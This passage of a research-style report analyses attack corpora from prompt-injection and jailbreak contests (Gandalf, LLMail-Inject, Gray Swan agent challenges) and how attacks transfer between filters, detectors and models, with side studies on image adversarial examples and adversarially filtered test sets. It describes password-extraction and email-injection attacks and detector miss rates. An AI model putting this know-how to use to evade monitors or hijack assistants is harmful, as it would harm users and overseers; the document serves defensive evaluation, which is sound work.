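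In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten pitfalls and found at least three in every paper. Sampling bias (data that don't represent the real problem) affected 90% of the papers at least partly. Data snooping (using information that wouldn't be available in practice) affected 73%.

They also showed the effect of sampling bias by combining 10,000 benign apps from Google Play with malware from Chinese app stores. A classifier caught 96% of that malware, but 85% when the malware came from Google Play instead. One of the classifier's five strongest signs of a benign app was Google Play's web address, so it had partly learned to tell the stores apart. A team that combines blocked prompts from one product's log with harmless text from elsewhere risks training a filter that partly learns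 to tell those sources apart.

### When the filter changes during collection

Operators update their filters, and vendors update the models behind them, sometimes without changing the name. A log that spans an update has two source defenders. Attackers wrote the earlier entries against the old version and the later ones against the new, and the same message may count as harmless before the update and as an attack after it.

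In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) rebuilt a published hate-speech detector whose description named only "GPT-4" and ran it on three dated versions of that model. Its recall on the same tweets was 82%, 41% and 62%. If a platform received 100 hateful posts a month and moved through these versions in turn, its log would contain 82 posts, then 41, then 62. Hate speech would seem to halve and then partly rebound, although only the filter had changed.

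Guarded chatbots also vary in how often they resist attacks. Evertz and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get a secret key out of each of several models, using 16 types of attack. The attempts succeeded 4.6% of the time on one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% on the next, so an update can make a defender weaker. A corpus that combined the successes from both versions under a single model name would contain about 207 attacks, 78% of them against the weaker version.

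A log can mix defenders even without an update. On Bluesky, software from the company Hive assigns six of the nine main harm labels, including self-harm, while human moderators assign the labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats. We can therefore learn little about the service's misses in one category from its misses in another.

Running one fixed version of the filter over the whole log, as the LLMail-Inject organizers did with their detectors, makes the decisions comparable. But the attackers were adapting to the version they faced at the time, so each entry also needs to record that version. Researchers often leave out version details. Of the 72 papers on language models and security that Evertz and colleagues reviewed, 73.6% didn't identify the exact model they had used, and none discussed the omission.

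## Do attacks written for one filter get past other filters?

The most direct test is to send attacks that people wrote against one filter, unchanged, to other filters. The complete results would form a table with a row for each filter the attacks were written against, a column for each filter they were sent to, and the share of attacks that got through in each cell. Two large experiments, one on Gandalf and one on LLMail-Inject, fill in parts of this table.

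### Gandalf attacks against three defenses

From October 1 to November 7, 2024, Pfister and colleagues ran a randomized version of the game, which they call Gandalf-RCT after the randomized controlled trials used in medicine. Here the defense is the treatment. The late-2024 dataset comes from this trial, in which 15,448 players sent 279,675 prompts in 36,286 sessions. A session is one player's attempts at one level.

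The game randomly assigned each player one of three LLMs, an application, and an order for the three middle levels. The application was an open-ended chatbot, a chatbot allowed to discuss only wizards, or a program that summarizes texts.

Every player began at a level with no defense and went on to one with a weak prompt, a brief instruction in the system prompt. The middle levels were stronger:

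- The *word check* kept the weak prompt and added a program that blocks an exchange if it finds, or fails to find, certain words.
- The *LLM checker* kept the weak prompt and added a second call to the same LLM to judge the exchange.
- The *strict prompt* replaced the weak prompt with a much more detailed one.

The random order matters because players improve with practice and weaker players drop out, so in a fixed order the later levels would always get the more skilled attackers. Even with a random order, the cleanest comparison is between players at the first middle level they met, since a player had to beat one middle level to reach the next. Players also reuse what worked before. An attack logged against the strict prompt may have started as an attack on the word check, which makes its source defender uncertain.

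The game alone can't show transfer, because players sent each attack to only one defense. Pfister and colleagues therefore replayed part of the data:

1. They took the last prompt of every session at the middle levels, whether or not the player had succeeded. They used only the open-ended chatbot and the wizard chatbot, since refusals are hard to recognize in summaries.
2. They removed duplicates.
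3. They sent each prompt to the weak-prompt level and to all three middle levels, with its original LLM and application.
4. They dropped the prompts that the weak-prompt level refused, considering them too simple to be realistic exploits.
5. They recorded which of the three middle defenses blocked each remaining prompt.

Only 14.5% of the prompts were blocked by all three defenses. Pfister and colleagues also calculated that a combined defense, which blocks a prompt if at least one of the three does, would stop 87%. So about 13% got past all three, and about 72.5% were blocked by only one or two.

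| Result on resubmission | Share of prompts | Share if each defense blocked half at random |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked by all three | 14.5% | 12.5% |
| Blocked by one or two | about 72.5% | 75% |
| Blocked by none | about 13% | 12.5% |

The observed shares are close to what three coin tosses would produce. Knowing that one defense blocked a prompt seems to reveal little about whether the other two did. This doesn't mean that the defenses act at random, and they probably don't each block half of the prompts. When only one or two defenses block a prompt, two of the three pairs disagree about it, so the average pair disagreed on about 48% of the prompts (two thirds of 72.5%).

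These shares also put limits on the rate of transfer. Let s₀, s₁ and s₂ be the shares of prompts blocked by none, exactly one and exactly two of the defenses. Pick one case at random in which a defense let a prompt through, then pick one of the other two defenses at random. The chance that the other defense also lets the prompt through is:

(3s₀ + s₁) / (3s₀ + 2s₁ + s₂)

The denominator counts every case in which a defense let a prompt through. A prompt that no defense blocked supplies three such cases and always gets past the other defense. A prompt that exactly one defense blocked supplies two cases and gets past the other defense half the time. A prompt that two defenses blocked supplies one case and never gets past the other defense. With s₀ at 13% and s₁ and s₂ adding up to 72.5%, an attack that beat one of these defenses on resubmission had between a 35% chance (if s₁ is zero) and a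 61% chance (if s₂ is zero) of beating another.

### What the 14.5% leaves out

The fourth step of the replay lowered the 14.5% share of attacks blocked by all three filters, because it removed the prompts that the weak-prompt level refused. All three would probably have blocked most of those prompts, since the word check and the LLM checker both contain the weak prompt and the strict prompt is a more thorough version of it. The finding therefore applies to attacks that had already passed a minimum test of strength.

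Pfister and colleagues counted an answer as blocked only if it contained one of a list of stock refusal phrases. A chatbot that kept the password by changing the subject would therefore count as beaten, so the share of prompts that would have extracted the password from all three defenses is probably below 13%.

Some of the disagreement may also be superficial. The wizard chatbot's word check blocks every message that doesn't mention wizards, so it can block a prompt written for another level no matter how well the prompt hides its purpose. The open-ended chatbot's word check blocks messages containing certain common words, including many harmless questions. On 60 harmless prompts written to resemble attacks, its false positive rate was 24% to 28%, depending on the LLM, compared with 2% to 14% for the LLM checker. A filter that blocks so much will stop many attacks written for other filters,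 but that isn't good evidence that it recognizes them.

The most important gap is that Pfister and colleagues split the results by LLM and application but not by the defense that each prompt originally targeted. In every combination of LLM and application, each of the three defenses caught some prompts that the other two missed. The pooled figures include prompts sent back to the level they were written for, where a winning prompt has an advantage, so transfer between different defenses could be lower than the range of 35% to 61%.

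Lakera's published data may be enough to fill this gap. Its *gandalf rct subsampled* dataset, a smaller version of the game's records, lists each prompt with its level, defense and LLM, the component that blocked it, and the order in which the player encountered the levels. Lakera has also published the resubmission data, about 107,000 rows. An analyst who can match the two datasets could build the full table for these three defenses and limit it to the first middle level each player encountered.

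### Whole sessions and a newer model

Pfister and colleagues also replayed whole sessions. They chose players whose final prompt had revealed the password and got past all three defenses when resubmitted, then sent every prompt from those sessions to the defenses. A combined defense that locks a player out after three blocked prompts would have stopped 75% of these players, because it would have blocked enough of their earlier, failed attempts. A corpus that keeps only the successful prompts leaves out those attempts, so researchers can't use it to measure how many attackers a lockout would stop.

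The 75% is optimistic because players in a replay can't react to the lockout. Someone who knew about it could send fewer risky prompts or start again under a new identity. The lockout also affects harmless users who trigger the defense several times.

In another replay, the researchers sent stored prompts to GPT-4o, which no player in the trial had faced. More of the prompts went unblocked than with the three original LLMs. Pfister and colleagues point out that many of GPT-4o's answers withheld the password without using any of the listed refusal phrases. The higher count may therefore be due more to the list, which they had put together with other models in mind, than to the attacks transferring well.

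Even a defense that keeps its name can behave differently in a new application. The following table gives the share of players in the live game who failed to get the password from GPT-4o-mini:

| Application | Word check | LLM checker | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended chatbot | 66% | 56% | 88% |
| Wizard chatbot | 41% | 75% | 63% |
| Summarizer | 55% | 88% | 92% |

The LLM checker was the weakest of the three defenses in open-ended chat and the strongest for the wizard chatbot, probably in part because a second check there also blocked off-topic answers. The table doesn't measure transfer, since these players wrote new attacks for each defense, but it does show that the LLM checker was in effect a different filter in each application. A company that adopts this kind of defense can't assume that attacks gathered on one of these versions will be as hard for its own version to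 block.

### Two phases of LLMail-Inject

LLMail-Inject compares how the same detectors did on attacks from two phases of its contest, rather than checking where several defenses agree on one set of attacks.

The first phase of the LLMail-Inject challenge ran from December 2024 to February 2025. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) describes several scenarios in which participants attacked an email assistant. The scenarios differed, for example, in how many emails the assistant read and whether it was certain to read the attacker's. Each scenario had ten levels, one for each combination of five defenses and two models, Phi-3 and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini also had some protection of its own, because OpenAI had trained it to prioritize some sources of instructions over others.

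Teams earned points for each level they solved, with a bonus for levels that few others had solved. This gave them a reason to attack the harder defenses too. One prize-winner reported changing technique because the LLM judge would detect the original one, and so contributed different attacks for different defenses.

By the end of the phase, 224 teams had made 370,724 submissions, each aimed at a single level. Trying one email on ten levels meant sending it ten times, which probably helps explain why the full dataset has more than twice as many entries as unique prompts. It also means a unique prompt can have several source defenders.

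The second phase started on March 13, 2025, and reused two of the scenarios. Besides adding a blocklist to catch paraphrases of earlier successes, the organizers made these changes, according to Microsoft:

- They cleaned up incoming text before the assistant read it.
- They updated the text classifier and the judge's prompt, and moved TaskTracker to newer LLMs.
- They reworded the system prompt and the user's request to discourage the assistant from following instructions in emails.

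Success was rarer in phase 2, because of the changes or the different set of participants. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling (2026)*, which reuses the data to train detectors, puts complete successes at 0.814% of submissions in phase 1 and 0.337% in phase 2. Phase 2 had roughly 90,000 submissions, so it produced about 300 complete successes, compared with about 3,000 in phase 1. A corpus of only complete successes would therefore contain very little from phase 2.

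### Harder for one filter, easier for another

To compare the phases, Abdelnabi and colleagues ran their detectors on the larger set of prompts that had triggered the email tool, whether or not those prompts had been detected. Spotlighting has no recall score because it only marks outside text and does not flag attacks.

| Detector | Recall, phase 1 prompts | Recall, phase 2 prompts | Miss rate |
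|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, first version | 60.4% | 42.5% | 39.6% → 57.5% |
| TaskTracker on Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% | 23.9% → 10.4% |
| LLM judge | 99.4% | 96.5% | 0.6% → 3.5% |

Recall moved in opposite directions for the text classifier and TaskTracker, so neither corpus can be called harder without naming the filter. Average recall across the three detectors changed little, from 78.6% to 76.2%, so reporting only the average would have hidden both changes.

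The LLM judge's recall fell by less than 3 points, but its misses rose nearly sixfold, from 6 to 35 per thousand attacks. The text classifier's misses rose by less than half. Which detector declined more depends on whether one counts the attacks caught or the attacks missed. The misses matter more for a company that relies on the judge as its last line of defense.

The three detectors ranked in the same order on both sets of prompts, with the judge first and the text classifier last, but the gaps between them changed. TaskTracker led the text classifier by 16 points on the phase 1 prompts and by 47 points on the phase 2 prompts. A team deciding whether TaskTracker was worth the extra resources could have reached opposite conclusions depending on which corpus it used, even though both had the same name, organizers and attacker's goal.

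Abdelnabi and colleagues warn that the two phases are not a controlled comparison. The choice of subset complicates the comparison further, because a prompt counts only if it made the assistant call its tool, and the assistant in phase 2 had stricter instructions. Phase 2 prompts therefore had to be more persuasive to be counted. If forceful prompts also produce a clearer signal in a model's internal activations, TaskTracker would catch more of them even if no attacker had changed strategy. The blocklist could also have had an effect, by giving participants a reason to avoid wording from phase 1 that the text classifier may have recognized. Both explanations fit the table, and these data can't show which is right.

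Whatever the cause, the table shows that a detector's recall on one set of successful attacks was a poor guide to its recall on another, even though both sets came from the same contest a few months apart.

### Replays on models outside the contest

Abdelnabi and colleagues also replayed stored attacks on models that hadn't been part of the contest. The attack success rates were:

| Receiving model | Attack success rate |
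|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% |
| GPT-5 mini | 47% |
| Meta SecAlign | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 22.8% |

Rates this high are plausible only for attacks selected because they had already worked. Only about 12% of phase 1 submissions had made the contest's own assistant call its tool. The rates therefore measure how well successful attacks transfer, and a random sample of the corpus would do much worse.

The replayed attacks worked most often on GPT-4o, which is unsurprising because it is a close relative of GPT-4o-mini, one of the two models in the contest. More than one in five also worked on GPT-5, even though OpenAI released it months after the contest ended and no participant could have tested an attack on it. Nearly a third worked on SecAlign, which Meta trained specifically to resist prompt injection.

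The differences between the models are just as large. The same stored attacks were two and a half times as successful on GPT-4o as on GPT-5. GPT-5 mini was about twice as vulnerable as GPT-5, even though both come from the same company and generation, so relying on its figure alone would overestimate the danger to GPT-5.

These rates also don't measure how vulnerable each model is to an attacker who targets it. Nobody revised the attacks that GPT-5 refused, so its 22.8% is the success rate of attacks that weren't adapted to it. The contest's successful teams had needed dozens or hundreds of attempts against a single defense.

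### Much transfers, but unevenly

One reading of these experiments is that a corpus gathered against one filter is useful well beyond it. In the Gandalf replay, an attack that got past one defense got past another at least a third of the time. Old emails from LLMail-Inject worked on a newer and stronger model. Both success rates would be near zero if the attacks worked only against the defenses they were written for. A company that has never tested its chatbot would learn something from either corpus, because every stored attack that succeeds reveals a real weakness.

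The other reading is that transfer varies too much to predict from the corpus alone. In one replay, it ranged from 22.8% to 58% across four models. The text classifier and TaskTracker moved in opposite directions between two phases of one contest. Prompt injection detectors in general show similar swings. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, the best detector on one benchmark caught only 2% of the attacks in another, at a 1% false positive rate.

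The evidence supports both readings, which are compatible. It is stronger for the claim that some attacks transfer, since that claim needs only examples and the experiments produced thousands. The evidence that transfer is uneven rules out a single transfer rate, but it is too coarse to show which pairs of defenders share weaknesses, because the Gandalf replay pools the source defenses and the contest's phases differ in several ways at once.

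Both experiments also keep the attacker's goal fixed. Against every defense, the Gandalf prompts are meant to extract a password and the LLMail-Inject emails are meant to trigger an unauthorized message. Another product may have no password to reveal and no email tool to call. The rates above therefore measure transfer to a different filter or model on the same task, which is probably easier than the transfer that most reuse of these corpora requires.

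## Why do some attacks carry over to other systems and others not?

There are four main explanations for why attacks carry over to other systems. Two systems may share training data or a base model and so have the same weaknesses. They may have learned to rely on the same features of the input, even if they have little else in common. Their makers may have trained them toward the same defensive goal, which leaves similar gaps. Or the attack may exploit the task itself, so any system that does the task is vulnerable. These explanations overlap, but they lead to different predictions about which systems yield attacks that also work on others.

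### Two contests with many models

The largest tests on LLMs come from two public contests run by Gray Swan AI, a security company. Both targeted *agents*, LLMs that act through tools such as email or a code editor. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the first contest, held in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, and over 62,000 succeeded.

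*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest in which 464 participants attempted 271,588 indirect attacks against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Of these, 8,648 succeeded. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Both teams replayed successful attacks on other models. Zou and colleagues found that attacks on the more robust models, those that resisted best, tended to work on weaker models too. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 attacks, at most nine for each pair of model and scenario, and found the same pattern:

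| Model that the attacks had beaten | Attacks replayed | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% (rerun) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Over 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | Over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 make up only 1.6% of the replayed set, so an average over the whole set mostly describes attacks on weaker models. Opus 4.5 failed against 2.5% of the set, or about 67 attacks. At least 22 of those had succeeded against it before. Without them, its failure rate would be at most about 1.7%.

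### How much of the asymmetry is arithmetic

Attacks would transfer more often from a strong model to a weak one than the reverse, whatever they exploited. Suppose a strong model S and a weak model W face the same attacks. The transfer rate from S to W is P(both fail) / P(S fails), and the rate from W to S is P(both fail) / P(W fails). The first rate divided by the second is P(W fails) / P(S fails). If S fails 0.5% of the time and W fails 8.5%, attacks that beat S transfer to W 17 times as often as attacks that beat W transfer to S, even if the models have no special weakness in common.

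Attacks that beat Opus 4.5 also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro at least 44% of the time, while the usual success rate against Gemini is 8.5%. If the two models' failures were independent, these rates would be about the same, so the gap suggests that the models share weaknesses.

The formula also predicts more transfer from Qwen than the replay found. Attacks on Opus 4.5 beat Qwen at least 44% of the time, and no model's ASR exceeded 8.5%. At least 2.6% of Qwen's 276 attacks, or about seven, should therefore have beaten Opus 4.5, but at most one did. A likely reason is that participants didn't send both models the same attacks. Someone facing Qwen could stop at a simple attack that they would have had to keep improving against Opus 4.5.

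The 44–81% transfer figure may also be inflated because, as Dziemian and colleagues warn, participants could see a strategy work on one model and adapt it for others. If someone refined an attack on easy models before trying it on Opus 4.5, we would expect it to still work on the easy ones. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so a few people's habits could strongly affect the results. Bazinska and colleagues prevented players from adapting attacks across models by assigning each player to a single model.

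Differences between scenarios may also explain part of the result. In the main rounds, participants beat Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios, but Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The 44 attacks may therefore come from scenarios in which every model is easy to attack. Comparing attacks from different sources within the same scenario would help separate strong attacks from easy scenarios.

Transfer rates may, however, understate how well attacks carry over, because each replay was a single try. Many attacks failed even when the organizers reran them on the model where they had first succeeded. A transfer rate of 50% may therefore mean that an attack works about as well on other models as on its source.

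### Common origins are not enough

Zou and colleagues found that models from the same provider, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, tended to fail against the same attacks. Such models probably share training data and safety methods, and perhaps a base model, so we can't tell from the contest which of these matters.

The later contest suggests that sharing a provider isn't enough for attacks to carry over from one model to another. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded against Opus 4.5 more than 10% of the time, but attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5, from the same company and generation, did not.

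Image classifiers allow cleaner tests, because researchers can choose what two models have in common. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared two classifiers with the same architecture, one ordinary and one trained to resist attacks. Across seven attack methods, attacks built against the ordinary classifier fooled the resistant one at most 2.2% of the time, and attacks built against the resistant one fooled the ordinary one at most 6.4% of the time.

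Another test used systems that answer questions about images. Each system used either CLIP, a widely used image encoder, or one of three versions of CLIP retrained to resist attacks. Attacks on the original CLIP fooled the systems with retrained versions at most 0.6% of the time, even though all four encoders have the same base model.

In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether text attacks carry over between decision models, which choose among given answers instead of writing their own. They edited inputs to mislead one such model, Jev, and gave the same edited inputs to five others. One of the five, from the company AutoTrust, had learned partly from Jev's answers. Yet the edits misled it on 12.5% of the inputs it had originally judged correctly, the lowest rate of the five. The others ranged from 12.8% to 22.5%. AutoTrust's model may be harder to fool in general,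 but learning from Jev's answers didn't make it unusually vulnerable to attacks on Jev.

### Predictive features and one model's flaws

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to fool an image classifier. Classifiers learn patterns that help predict the right label but that people don't notice. Suppose a faint texture is common in photos of cats. An attacker who adds it to a photo of a dog is using a clue that other classifiers have probably learned too. An attack can also exploit an irregularity that arose by chance when one model was trained and has nothing to do with cats. This second kind of attack should rarely transfer to other classifiers.

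To tell the two apart, they repeated an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes:

1. They altered each training photo so that a model gave it a chosen wrong label.
2. They stored the photo under that wrong label.
3. They trained a new model on these photos and tested it on ordinary ones.

To a person, every label in this training set looks wrong. The new model can beat the 10% accuracy of guessing only if the alterations contain real information about the classes. It reached 62.0% when the wrong labels were chosen at random. In a harder version, every class received the label of the next class, so the visible object consistently pointed to the wrong answer, and the model still reached 33.4%.

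Crawford and colleagues then repeated both versions with attacks built not to transfer. Each alteration had to fool one model without changing the prediction of a group of models trained in the same way from different random starts. Accuracy fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, about the level of guessing, so the new model had learned almost nothing about the classes from these attacks.

They were also fragile. After random cropping, flipping, rotation and color changes, only 3.9% still received the false label, compared with 95.1% of ordinary attacks. A corpus of misses can contain similar accidents, which is one reason retraining a filter makes some of its old misses disappear.

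Attacks carry over more often when the attacker may change the image more. Each color value in a photo runs from 0 to 255. When the attacker could change a value by at most 1, about 64% of the successful attacks on an ordinary model barely affected separately trained copies of it. When the limit was 8, that share fell to 0.2%. Attackers limited to small changes mostly exploit flaws specific to one model, while larger changes let them mostly use clues that the copies share.

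### Models trained to resist attacks

In *adversarial training*, developers train a model on attacked inputs with the correct labels. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 image classifiers in this way and compared them with ordinary versions. For the transfer test, they wrote attacks against four small architectures and sent them to eight larger ones, using both versions of each. The table shows the average accuracy of the receiving models on 2,000 attacked images, so a lower number means more transfer:

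| Attacks written against | Ordinary receiving models | Adversarially trained receiving models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained models | 26.6% | 13.2% |

The adversarially trained models did best against attacks made for ordinary models and worst against those made for other adversarially trained models. Awad and colleagues think adversarially trained models learn similar features. In a photo of an ostrich, for example, the adversarially trained model relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied more on feather texture and background.

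However, they let attacks change each color value by up to 16, although the models had trained against changes of only 2. Wang and colleagues argue that tests with a limit of 16 can exaggerate transfer, because such large distortions may make many models fail even if the models share no particular weakness. Their own tests used a limit of 4 and only images that every model had classified correctly before the attack.

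Under these conditions, attacks on one of four adversarially trained classifiers fooled the others 5.8% of the time on average. Attacks on an ordinary classifier fooled three other ordinary ones 2.8% of the time. The difference is larger than it looks, because even direct attacks on the adversarially trained classifiers succeeded only 14% to 42% of the time. Still, the results of this stricter test are much less dramatic than those in the table above.

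Transfer was far higher among purifiers, programs that clean an image before a classifier sees it. Wang and colleagues wrote attacks against one purifier based on a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and these attacks succeeded 58% to 96% of the time against eight other purifiers. This kind of transfer is easier because every purifier was used with the same classifier, so an attack only had to survive a different cleaning method.

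Attacks written against a stronger defense carried over better here too. Attacks written against the diffusion purifier beat a simple averaging blur 94.2% of the time and DiffPure, a stronger purifier, 63.6% of the time. Attacks written against the blur beat DiffPure only 7.4% of the time. No contest participants were reusing successful attacks across systems, so reuse can't explain this asymmetry.

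Attacks made against a robust model can still fail to transfer. Crawford and colleagues also attacked an adversarially trained model with a limit of 8. About 37% of the successful attacks barely affected separately trained copies of that model, compared with 0.2% for the ordinary model at the same limit. The adversarially trained model's share fell below 4% only when they raised the limit to 32.

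### Weaknesses in the task itself

Every agent has to tell instructions from outside text, and no model in either contest did this perfectly. Some attacks seem to exploit this shared weakness. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one participant, that together covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. In the earlier contest, one template worked in 45% to 58% of the scenarios on three Gemini models, and in 33% on two models from other companies.

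However, this explanation can't account for most of the results. If attacks mainly exploited the task, the model they first beat would matter little, and attacks that beat Qwen would often work on Opus 4.5. Zou and colleagues also note that most attacks were closely tailored to one model and one scenario.

An attack can also seem to transfer when it hasn't, because a heavily edited message may no longer be an attack. Lan and colleagues checked for this by giving each edited input to two other LLMs and counting an attack as successful only if both still found the original answer. The rates given above for the five decision models include this check. Without it, they would have been 39% to 52% instead of 12.5% to 22.5%.

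The check may be too strict because it also discards any valid attack that fools one of the two checking models. Those are the attacks most likely to transfer, so the true rates probably lie in between.

Zou and colleagues found contest submissions that satisfied the automatic judge without meeting the goal. An attack that exploits a loophole in the judge would seem to transfer to every model, so they used a stricter judge to choose attacks for their benchmark.

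### Choosing a source defender

These results favor a strong source defender, but few attacks succeed against one. At the contest's rates, 1,000 attempts would yield about 5 successful attacks against Opus 4.5 and 85 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. If 81% of the 5 also worked on a given receiving defender, a team would have about 4 useful attacks. The weaker source would yield the same number if only 5% of its 85 attacks transferred.

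Gathering attacks against a weak defender may therefore produce more useful ones for the same effort if the defender to be tested is also vulnerable. If that defender is strong, almost none of the attacks may work, as happened when attacks gathered against Qwen were tried on Opus 4.5. A team that wants a demanding test should gather attacks against a defender at least as strong as the one it plans to test.

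Building attacks against several systems, especially ones from different providers, is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't guarantee that the attacks will carry over widely. Lan and colleagues altered images to fool three decision models at once. After the same kind of check, the images fooled those three models 56% to 65% of the time, but fooled four other models only 6% to 32% of the time.

From the later contest's corpus, Dziemian and colleagues publicly released 95 attacks that had beaten Qwen but had not transferred to any closed-source model. This selection limits the harm the release could do, but it also makes the set a poor test for those models, because a near-perfect score would mostly reflect how the organizers chose the attacks.

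### Why text filters may be different

The contests tested how well the models themselves resisted attacks. In the later one, the organizers asked vendors to turn off any separate filters. Wang and colleagues likewise left out detectors that only flag suspicious inputs, because they expect these to behave like ordinary classifiers and not develop the same shared weaknesses.

Filters are also harder to rank from weak to strong. One filter may catch many attacks because it flags almost everything, while another may do so because it uses a signal that other filters ignore. There is no particular reason to expect an attack that gets past a strict word filter to also get past a probe of a model's internal activations. In LLMail-Inject, the text classifier and TaskTracker gave different results on which phase's attacks were harder.

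The most direct evidence on filtering comes from two tasks in *DecisionRobust*, with 50 messages each: spotting injected instructions and spotting spam in text messages. The models either chose a label from a list or judged whether a statement was true. The table shows how often edits built against Jev caused an error, again counting only edits that passed the check:

| Task | Jev (source) | Five other models |
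|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions, choosing a label | 77% | 14–28% |
| Injected instructions, judging a statement | 60% | 0–36% |
| Spam, choosing a label | 65% | 10–44% |
| Spam, judging a statement | 45% | 2–22% |

Some attacks transferred, but the other models usually made far fewer errors than Jev. Error rates also changed with the form of the question. The edits misled one model, Bosun, on 28% of the injection messages when it chose a label and on none when it judged a statement. These figures include both missed attacks and harmless messages wrongly flagged.

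The edits in *DecisionRobust* were meant to preserve each message's meaning, whereas attackers can rewrite a message completely. If text resembles images in this respect, the extra freedom should lead to more attacks that use clues shared across systems and therefore transfer better. *DecisionRobust* doesn't test this. It also can't show whether attacks gathered against stricter filters transfer better, because all of its edits targeted the same model.

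## Is the corpus a fair test for comparing defenses?

A team choosing between several filters often runs them all on one attack corpus and picks the highest scorer. This is fair only if the choice of which filter the attacks were gathered against doesn't favor some candidates. The most direct test of this condition comes from research on language understanding, where the "defender" is a model that answers questions and the "attacks" are questions it gets wrong.

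*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used each of 18 models to make harder versions of four test sets, then ranked all 18 on every version. The models date from about 2018 to 2021 and are tiny by current standards, the largest having about 1.5 billion parameters. But developers have built detectors on models like these. For example, Protect AI's prompt-injection classifier is a retrained version of DeBERTa-v3-base, one of the 18.

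### How AFLite filters a test set

Phang and colleagues made the harder versions with AFLite ("lightweight adversarial filtering"). *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced this algorithm, and *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) developed the theory behind it. AFLite is meant to remove examples that a model can solve by exploiting accidental clues. Such clues are common. In SNLI, one of the four datasets, the task is to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A model that saw only the second sentence chose the right answer 72% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

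MNLI, another of the four, has the same format with more varied texts. Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense. For each dataset and each filtering model, the procedure was:

1. Train the filtering model on a small part of the training data, such as 10% of MNLI. Use it to turn every remaining example into a list of numbers, called a representation.
2. Train 64 simple classifiers to predict the answers from these representations, each on a different random subset of the training examples.
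3. Give each example a predictability score, the share of the classifiers' predictions for it that are right. Predictions by classifiers that trained on the example don't count.
4. Remove examples with a score of at least 0.75. For a test example, that means at least 48 of the 64 classifiers got it right.
5. Repeat with the examples that are left, until a round finds few more to remove.

The original algorithm filters a dataset before anyone splits it into training and test data. Phang and colleagues changed it so that the classifiers scored test examples without training on them. In most cases, the first round alone removed more than half of the test set.

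The remaining examples resemble a corpus of one filter's misses, selected without being adapted to the filter. Partly trained copies of the models had done the filtering. The researchers then fully trained separate copies of all 18 models on the ordinary training data and tested them on every filtered set.

### Lower scores and different rankings

Filtering made all the tests harder, and stronger filtering models generally lowered scores more. On the unfiltered MNLI test, most models scored 80% to 90%. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. On the filtered Cosmos QA and SocialIQA tests, most models still scored well above chance.

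The ranking of the models depended on which model had filtered the test, even when cases where a model was tested on data it had filtered itself were excluded. The ranking changed most on MNLI and SNLI when the filtering model was strong. On the two common-sense tests, the better models still tended to rank near the top, though not in a consistent order.

Nearly every model also dropped several places in the ranking on sets filtered by a different copy of the same pretrained model. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall, and no model gained a place. Sharing a pretrained model with the filter was therefore enough to cause the drop. A detector may be at a similar disadvantage on a corpus if the source defender was built on the same public model, even if another company trained that defender.

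Le Bras and colleagues had earlier filtered SNLI with three models, and their results show the effect in percentage points instead of ranks. Here BERT and RoBERTa also trained on filtered data:

| Version of SNLI | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa's lead | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 91.3% | 92.6% | 1.3 points | 88.1% |
| Filtered with an older model, ESIM with GloVe | 74.7% | 78.9% | 4.2 points | 82.3% |
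| Filtered with BERT | 61.8% | 71.4% | 9.6 points | 80.3% |
| Filtered with RoBERTa | 57.0% | 62.6% | 5.6 points | 77.8% |

RoBERTa ranked first on all four versions, so filtering doesn't always reverse a ranking. But its lead was 4 points larger on the version filtered with BERT than on the one filtered with RoBERTa. A reader who saw only one of these versions couldn't tell how much of the lead was due to the filter.

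### Questions that people wrote to fool a model

In *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), people wrote the hard examples. The dataset (ANLI) has the same three answers as SNLI. Each worker received a short passage and an answer, and had to write a sentence for which that answer was correct but the model chose a different one. The worker saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. Other people then checked the examples that had fooled the model, and only confirmed errors went into the test sets.

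Workers faced BERT in round 1 and RoBERTa in rounds 2 and 3. In the later rounds, the system picked one of several trained copies of RoBERTa at random each time, so that workers wouldn't exploit the quirks of a single copy. The following scores are for a BERT and a RoBERTa that both trained only on SNLI and MNLI:

| Test | Written against | BERT | RoBERTa |
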